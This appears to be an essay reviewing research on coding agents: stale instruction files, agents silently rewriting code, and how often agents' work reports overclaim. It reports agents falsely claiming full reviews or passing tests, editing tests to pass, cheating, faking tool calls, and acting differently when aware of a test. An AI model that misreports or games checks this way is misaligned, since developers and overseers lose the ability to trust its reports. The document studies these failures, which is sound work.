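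The sentence also gave two orders, to follow the code and to report conflicts. Codex CLI reported conflicts in 80 runs, up from 2, very likely because of the second order. That order alone might have been enough to stop the silent rewrites, but Xu and Wu didn't test it separately.

### Three real stale lines

Both experiments used conflicts that the researchers had built. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, instead took three lines that had become false in active open-source projects:

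- In pyflow, which analyzes Python programs, AGENTS.md gave a command for testing one part of the project. The tests had since moved to another folder.
- In cog, which packages machine-learning models, the instruction files named the file that held a particular interface. The interface had since moved to another file.
- In aghub, written in Rust, CLAUDE.md listed the steps for adding a component and named a folder that had since moved.

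The researchers planted small bugs in the three projects to create 22 repair tasks. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code on each task with the stale line, with a corrected line and with no line, for a total of 732 runs.

| Stale line | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed with the stale line | Bugs fixed with the corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
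| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |

The outdated instructions had no detectable effect on whether agents fixed the bugs. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent reached the right place, usually within a few steps. A false path is easier to recover from than a false convention because the agent soon finds that the folder doesn't exist, whereas an agent that uses print in a project that uses logging throughout never gets an error.

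Whether agents used a stale line depended largely on whether the task required the command, file or folder it named. Every pyflow repair ended with a test, so nearly every run used the outdated command. None of the cog tasks needed the file that the stale line named, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. Sonnet made 12 of those 16 runs, searching the old folder even though the bug report gave the correct location.

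The stale test command created a little extra work for Sonnet, which made about 7.8 tool calls per run with it and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only detectable difference in effort for any of the three lines, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference of that size.

The outdated test command also had a less visible effect. The agents shortened its output by passing it through another program, such as tail, which prints only the last few lines. The computer then reported whether tail had succeeded, which it always had, even when the test program had found no tests to run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing. The output showed that no tests had run, and the agents went on to test their repairs properly,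 but an automatic count of successful test commands would have recorded the empty check as a pass.

Only 21 of the 133 final replies told the user about the outdated path, and 17 of those came from Sonnet runs in which the agent had run into the problem while checking its fix. No agent suggested correcting the line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. In some runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated lines and explained that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. That restraint is reasonable, although in Gao and Chen's sessions, agents did edit these files during ordinary work. But unless an agent at least mentions the problem, the next session will start with the same false line.

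Deleting a stale line helped less than correcting it. After the outdated procedure was deleted, agents still guessed the old aghub folder in 20 of 80 runs because it seemed a natural place for the code. Deleting the outdated test command didn't reduce Sonnet's tool calls, since it then had to work out how to run the tests.

The study tested only three lines, all on small bugs with one company's models. It shows that a stale line can be nearly harmless, but not how often that is true.

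### Rules written to change the code

Xu and Wu stipulated that the instruction file in their projects was wrong. They treat "Use print() for progress messages" as a description of old code phrased as a command. But a team that had just decided to replace logging with print could write the same line. The existing code would immediately contradict it, and an agent that followed the code would undo the team's decision. As with Anscombe's shopping list, you can't tell from the words alone which side has to change.

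Besides file locations, Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import others. They confirmed that 33 of these, or 18%, were already broken when they were written. In 26 of the 33, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file.

One team wrote that agents must not import MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 violations when the team wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study, so the team was evidently making progress. If an agent in that project had followed Xu and Wu's sentence, it would have seen more than a hundred imports of MUI and might have added another. Another project banned a standard Go library from its business code, but the number of violations was 107 at both the start and the end. Those counts don't show whether the team still intended to enforce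 the ban.

An agent that trusts the code over written instructions could spread a mistake. Suppose an instruction file forbids writing customers' email addresses to the log, but three older modules do it. The agent would log the addresses too, even though the team wrote the rule to stop the practice.

Conflicts between import rules and the code were much more likely to exist from the start than to develop later. Only four of the 184 rules held when written and were broken by the end, according to the checking program. For file locations, the split was nearly even, with stale mentions making up about 44% of the real errors. An agent that sees only the conflict should therefore give more weight to a written rule about imports than to a written file location. However, the study followed instruction files for a median of only 67 days, so it would have missed most rules that teams abandoned later.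 It also didn't cover conventions such as whether to use print or logging, and it remains unclear how often those instructions are outdated and how often they state a goal.

In real projects, agents seem to follow import rules even when older code breaks them. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits that could have added a forbidden import and confirmed that 14 did. The rate was 0.29% for commits that showed signs of an agent's help and 0.16% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these commits probably had no need for the forbidden import, so the low rates are only weak evidence that agents obey the rules. But they suggest that following written rules over existing code, which did harm in Xu and Wu's projects, can be useful where a team is trying to change its code.

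### Telling a rule from a description

Xu and Wu suggest that model developers should train models to separate rules from descriptions. An agent should follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" whatever earlier programmers did, but it can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code. This distinction works for clear cases, but many lines in instruction files are commands that could be either rules or descriptions.

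Version history can often help, because it shows whether the instruction or the code that contradicts it is newer. If the code is newer, the instruction is probably out of date, as with the three lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied. If the instruction is newer, it is probably a goal the code doesn't meet yet, as with most of the broken import rules.

The agent has to look up the age of the line itself, because developers had edited all three of those files since the code moved, one of them 13 times, without touching the stale line. The comparison can also mislead, because a developer may have copied an old convention into a new file by mistake, or a careless recent change may have broken a rule that still applies. None of the three experiments tested whether agents would make this comparison or whether it would improve their choices.

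Some lines don't require the team to choose between the instructions and the code. If an instruction file names a folder that doesn't exist, the line is false until someone creates the folder. A program can check paths whenever an agent loads the file, which Mehtiyev and colleagues recommend but didn't test.

### Following, reporting and asking

When an agent can't tell whether a line is outdated or states a goal, it has several options.

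| What the agent does | If the line is outdated | If the line states a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the file in new code only | New code doesn't match the rest of the project | Correct |
| Rewrites existing code to match the file | Working code changes for no reason | The team gets a large change that it didn't request |
| Follows the existing code | Correct | The team has more old-style code to replace |
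| Asks first | Correct after a delay | Correct after a delay |

Rewriting is the worst choice in both columns. An agent that follows the file in new code leaves a small inconsistency that someone can easily reverse, but a wrong guess is much harder to fix once the agent has rewritten nine files.

Whether an agent should ask the team depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the team's time and a question takes 2. If p is the chance that the written instruction is outdated, following it wastes 10p minutes on average, and following the code wastes 10(1 − p). Asking takes less time than either when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

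If the agent makes its best guess and reports the conflict clearly, a reviewer might correct a wrong guess in 3 minutes. Guessing then adds at most 1.5 minutes of correction time on average, so asking first is no longer worthwhile. But if a wrong guess would take 50 minutes to correct even with a report, asking is worthwhile whenever p is between 0.04 and 0.96. An agent can therefore guess and report when the choice is between print and logging, but should ask before it changes how a program stores amounts of money.

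A report of the conflict is useful only if the user reads it and it helps them decide what to do. Claude Code named the conflict in its replies but treated the code as wrong, which could lead a user to "fix" code that was right. In a better report, the agent would name both conventions, say which one it used and why, and suggest correcting the instruction file if the line looks outdated. In an automated process where nobody reads the report, it is no better than a silent guess.

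Agents currently seldom ask the user for help. In Gao and Chen's sessions, they responded to only 9 of 2,034 failures by first asking the user. Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that an agent needed to finish its task. Claude Opus said that it was blocked in all eight of its trials, and Claude Sonnet did in two of eight. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did, and produced confident wrong work each time. Missing facts are a different problem from conflicting facts, but a model that doesn't stop when facts are missing may not stop when they conflict. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they had a real way to request help, so a model's behavior also depends on the tools it is given.

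Xu and Wu recommend that companies build their rule into the agent, so that existing code takes precedence for every user. The broken import rules are a good reason not to do this. A user who adds the sentence to a personal file can judge whether it suits their projects, but a company that makes it the default can't know which customers are in the middle of replacing old code. A safer default would be to check file locations and commands against the project, follow written rules when adding new code, leave existing code alone, and report any conflict.

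Teams can remove much of the uncertainty when they write the file. Ghimire and Damian advise developers to mark which rules are goals and to state the current exceptions. The team that was replacing MUI could write, "New code must not import MUI. Leave existing imports in place until we replace them." An agent that finds 74 MUI imports could then infer that the team expects them and that it shouldn't add another.

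## Whether an agent's report matches what it did

An agent's report of a conflict with an instruction file helps the user only if it is accurate. In one session, a user complained that a program's database tables were missing. The coding agent added code to create them and told the user that this "ensures tables exist", but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. The agent then found that its code threw away every database command because each began with a comment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, which comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents.

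The agent's message was a work report, its account of what it had done. Many developers read the report instead of the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and the results it received. A statement in the report is an overclaim if the trajectory contradicts it.

### How a report resembles a comment

Like a code comment, an agent's report describes behavior but isn't executed, so no compiler or test catches a false statement in it. People read the report because reading the record of what the agent did takes longer.

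A comment often starts out true and becomes false when someone changes the code. An agent's report mostly describes finished actions, so if "I ran the tests" is false, it was false when the agent wrote it. But claims about a current state, such as "the server is healthy", can go out of date as comments do.

When an agent's report doesn't match what it did, it is also clearer which side to correct than when a comment doesn't match its code. A comment can state what the code should do, like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, or describe what the code does, like the detective's record of what the man bought. A work report only describes what the agent did, so if an agent reports tests it never ran, the report is wrong, even if the user then asks the agent to run them.

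The agent that writes the report also did the work, so the report isn't independent evidence. An agent that misunderstands a bug is likely to make the wrong fix and then describe it as the right one. Programmers seldom gain anything from a false comment, but training may give a model an incentive to report falsely. If the people or programs that grade the model reward whatever looks successful, it can earn the reward by describing success.

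### What reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so "I updated seven files" counted as covering only one action. Four claims could therefore cover at most 7% of the 59 actions.

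A report can reasonably leave things out, since listing every action would make it as long as the log, but a reader should be able to check the claims it does make. About 63% of the claims described actions, such as editing a file, which a reader can check by looking for the matching log entry. Another 32% described outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", which a reader can confirm from the log only if the agent did something to verify them.

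Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans agents had stated earlier. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log, as if Anscombe's detective had copied the shopping list. But part of this result follows from the way the researchers measured it. They turned the report R, the plan P and the log L into sequences of action types and calculated

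repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The score then can't be above zero, whatever the agent wrote. It can be positive only when the agent departed from its plan, so some of the correlation would appear even if agents never copied their plans into their reports.

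### Descriptions of pull requests

When an agent submits a pull request, it writes a description for the people who will review the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared these descriptions with the code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each one with a formula:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

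The scope score measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. The file score falls if, for example, the description mentions tests but no test file changed. The task score measures whether the wording matches the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a strong mismatch.

The researchers found strong mismatches in 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate, 8.7%, and Devin the lowest, 0.4%. On 600 hand-labeled pull requests, the formula's precision was 74% and its recall 55%. If those figures held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the full range of scores.

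A larger problem is that the formula can't check most of what developers want to know. It can detect that an agent mentioned tests without changing a test file, but not that the tests failed or that the bug is still there.

The researchers classified the mismatches in 432 pull requests by hand, including partial ones. The most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. In another 22.0% the description understated the changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text.

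Some descriptions of missing changes may have been plans. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes such a description before it begins and then stops, reviewers get a plan where they expect an account of what the agent did.

Developers accepted 28% of the pull requests with strong mismatches and 80% of the others. Accepted pull requests took an average of 56 hours to merge if they had strong mismatches and 16 hours if they didn't. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 hours wasted per pull request, but a pull request can wait for days without anyone working on it. Unfinished work could explain both the poor description and the rejection. The researchers adjusted for the agent, task type and change size, but not for whether the agent had finished.

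### Claims of a complete review

To check whether an agent did what it reported, researchers need a task that leaves clear evidence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The agents had to review every file and report how they did so. All the files for a task fit within each model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

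The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's tool output contained at least one line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of files the agent had read. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs.

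The table shows five of the twelve models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Agent admitted the gap | Agent didn't mention it | Agent claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Failing to mention a gap is less serious than making a false claim, but the omission isn't innocent here because the researchers had asked the agents to explain what they covered.

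The generous standard misses some false claims. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. If the agent then claimed to have read everything in full, the researchers didn't count that as an overclaim.

But the tasks were unusually demanding. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler tasks. They acknowledge that the rates shouldn't be applied to all work by agents.

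They had also planted defects in the files to measure what users might miss.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unread and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unread and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Agent left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. But agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed defects at an even higher rate, so the false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim still does harm because it gives the user no reason to look further.

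Dividing the work among subagents, additional agents that each take part of a task, improved coverage but did not make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade subagents. Agents opened every file more often when subagents were required, but among the reviews that remained incomplete, between 83% and 100% of each model's reports were still misleading.

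### Whether training causes overclaims

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training fails to distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished. This could happen in two ways. A grader that sees only the final report may score a false claim of completion higher than an honest admission that the work is unfinished. Or the training tasks may be so easy that models always do the work they report, in which case they would never learn whether the reward was for doing the work or for reporting it. The difference would then appear only on longer tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

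The researchers didn't test either explanation, but some evidence supports the first. According to their summary, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then gave the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, though the rate might have been even higher without that training.

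Yang and colleagues describe a related case in which a model had to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making its predictions more accurate.

### Unfaithful claims in ordinary sessions

Yang and colleagues also studied how often reports are wrong in everyday development by taking one report from each of several hundred SWE-chat sessions and comparing its claims with the trajectory. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one "unfaithful" claim. This term is broader than "overclaim" because it includes both claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records establish. The researchers don't present this figure as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

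Mistakes in a separate set of 339 claims fell into four categories. For each claim, a user had challenged the agent, and the agent had admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to a different branch from the one the pull request used |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
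| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a program doesn't print a certain message in test mode, but it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was running properly, but the successful check was for an older version |

A few claims belonged to more than one category. The shares cover only mistakes that users noticed, and users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong explanation.

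Most of these agents hadn't made up the work they reported. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the pull request still didn't contain the merge. Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of agent time. The medians were three messages and under six minutes.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build new AI agents or improve existing ones, then checked 61 final reports against the records. In nine reports, the coding agent claimed to have completed something when the records showed otherwise. The researchers found fewer of these contradictions in harder work, and none in reports that admitted partial failure. This suggests that admissions of failure are more credible than claims of success, perhaps because training gives agents little reason to invent a failure.

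A coding agent's report can also be accurate when its work is poor. In eleven of the 50 attempts to build a new agent, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases available during development. These eleven agents averaged 9.9 on hidden cases covering the rest of the request. A report that gave only the first score would have been accurate, even though the new agent hardly worked.

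### Why the rates differ

The four studies give very different rates because they counted different things.

| Study | Type of work | What counted as a mismatch | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests | A low similarity score between the description and the changes | 1.7% of pull requests |
| Wang and colleagues | Building and improving agents | A claim of completion that the records contradict | 15% of reports |
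| Yang and colleagues | Everyday coding sessions | Any claim that the records contradict or don't support | 37% of reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | Long file reviews | A false claim of a full review, or silence about a gap | 55% of all runs, 80% of incomplete runs |

Different definitions explain much of the spread. Gong and colleagues could detect only mismatches visible in the changed files, while Yang and colleagues checked each claim against everything the agent had done. Even within OverclaimBench, the rate is 36% of all runs if only false claims count, and 80% of incomplete runs if silence also counts.

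Yang and colleagues tested a detector on 2,356 claims, and their published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of them, or one in five, were unfaithful. Each report contained nearly six claims on average, faithful or not. If the unfaithful ones were scattered at random, about 70% of reports would have at least one, but only 37% did. Unfaithful claims therefore cluster, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest of the report.

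None of the rates in the table answers the question of a user who has just read "I reviewed every file". That user needs to know how often the claim is false when an agent makes it. In OverclaimBench, agents made the claim falsely in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if all 366 of those reports also claimed a full review, the share of false claims would be

409 / (409 + 366) ≈ 53%

If some of the 366 made no such claim, the share would be higher. In long reviews like these, a user should therefore assume the claim is more likely false than true until they have confirmed it in the log.

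### Checking the claim that all tests pass

A developer can check a report one claim at a time. Suppose an agent has to fix the shipping function so that orders of exactly 50 ship free, and its report ends with "All tests pass." The trajectory shows four steps:

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the project's whole test suite | 212 tests passed |
| 2 | Changed > to >= in the shipping function | File saved |
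| 3 | Ran only the tests for the shopping cart | 14 tests passed |
| 4 | Edited the cart's discount code | File saved |

**Which command ran?** The agent did run tests in steps 1 and 3. In another session, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the text of the test files. Checking the commands could have been enough there to show that no tests had run.

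The developer should also look at the output. In the experiments with outdated test commands, some commands appeared to succeed although they had found no tests to run. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the line of output showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean." The checker can print the same line when it finds errors.

No test ran on the version of the code the agent delivered. Step 1 tested the old shipping function. Step 3 tested the new one, but the agent edited the discount code afterward.

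The 14 tests in step 3 were a small part of the suite and may not have covered an order of exactly 50. If the other tests include the generated one that checks for a charge of 5 on such an order, that test will now fail even though the fix is correct.

The trajectory therefore shows only that the 14 cart tests passed after the shipping fix and before the discount edit. It contains no failed test, so it doesn't contradict "All tests pass". The developer can check that claim by running the whole suite, which may take less time than reading the trajectory. But a new run can't show what the agent did earlier, so the trajectory is still the only way to check a claim such as "I read every file."

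The developer should also check whether the agent edited any tests. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models often passed impossible tests by changing them. A report that all tests passed would have been true in those cases but misleading.

The same questions apply to other claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was built for. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung. The test had run on the right version and passed, but it didn't cover what the agent had promised.

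### What a log cannot settle

An agent's claim can be true even if the agent never confirmed it. One agent reported that an installation command had created the file package-lock.json. The log showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the command had succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterward. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because this command normally creates the file. A stricter checker would call it unsupported, so the measured rate of unsupported claims depends partly on how much the checker is allowed to infer.

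Logs can also leave out what a checker needs, such as an image the user supplied or the state of a server. Yang and colleagues first collected 395 disputed claims but couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't establish the state of the work. They left those 56 out of their four categories, which therefore describe the better-documented mistakes.

Explanations of causes are particularly hard to check. An agent debugging a silent audio stream blamed one component. It later bypassed that component and several others, and the sound worked. The log shows that the bypass helped, but not which of the bypassed components was at fault.

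Even a complete log wouldn't show whether an agent was lying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that an agent may believe it has reached the state it describes. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by checking only whether the agent did the work it reported. That check is enough to decide whether to believe the report, but for training it matters whether the agent was mistaken or lying.

All of this assumes that the log is reliable. Normally the software around the model records each action, so the agent can't choose what goes in. If an agent can alter the log, the log is no more trustworthy than the agent's own report. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

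### How well automated judges check reports

Checking every claim by hand takes too long when agents do most of the work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives a language model (GPT-6 Astra) the report and the trajectory up to that point. The model picks out the claims it can check, looks for evidence about each, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with the relevant excerpt and a reason. The four categories of mistake guide the search. For example, the model checks whether a successful test was run on the version named in the report.

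The researchers compared this with simply asking the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 91% | 87% |
| Simple question | 79% | 60% |

In one report, an agent claimed a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries would load as the user scrolled. The code instead had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, but the simple question didn't reveal it.

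These results are much better than those of tools that look for false comments, partly because a trajectory records what happened, while a comment checker often has to work out what the code would do. But they may be somewhat too high because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their labels could share errors with the detector. They also recommend using the detector to support human review, not replace it.

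Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a model as a judge. They asked it whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When a person checked 99 of its answers against the same logs, the model had accepted 67% of the claims and the person accepted 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected seven that the person accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 36% isn't an estimate for all reports, because they chose the sample to include each type of verdict.

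Giving a judge more access doesn't fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with tools can find the decisive evidence, reach the right conclusion, and still abandon it because someone asserts the opposite. Warnings reduced this but didn't eliminate it. A work report is full of confident assertions, so a good score from a judge that has read it is weak evidence unless the judge can point to the part of the log that supports each claim.

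### How companies measure false claims

AI companies have begun to report this behavior in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without checking them, which puts it in the same position as a developer who reads only the agent's report.

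A good score on one measure may not carry over to another. According to a blog summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026), the model's rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Both results can be correct because summarizing code and reviewing a large collection of files are different tasks.

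Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In a discussion of Anthropic's latest card, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure covers general behavioral audits, not completion claims in particular, and doesn't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

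The choice of measure also affects what models learn. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 8 of 82 incomplete runs in OverclaimBench, so it would look like one of the most honest models if a company counted only false statements. But it admitted that its review was incomplete in only 20 of those runs. Training against false statements alone could teach a model to write less about its work instead of describing it accurately.

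Yang and colleagues suggest a test that would separate these cases. An evaluator would write three reports on the same piece of work: one overstated, one accurate, and one so cautious that it claims almost nothing. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip, a short on-screen explanation, in seven places. In one of those places, it had added only the supporting code, and the tooltip never appeared. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but hide the work the agent had done. An accurate report would list the places where the tooltip works and name the one where it is missing.
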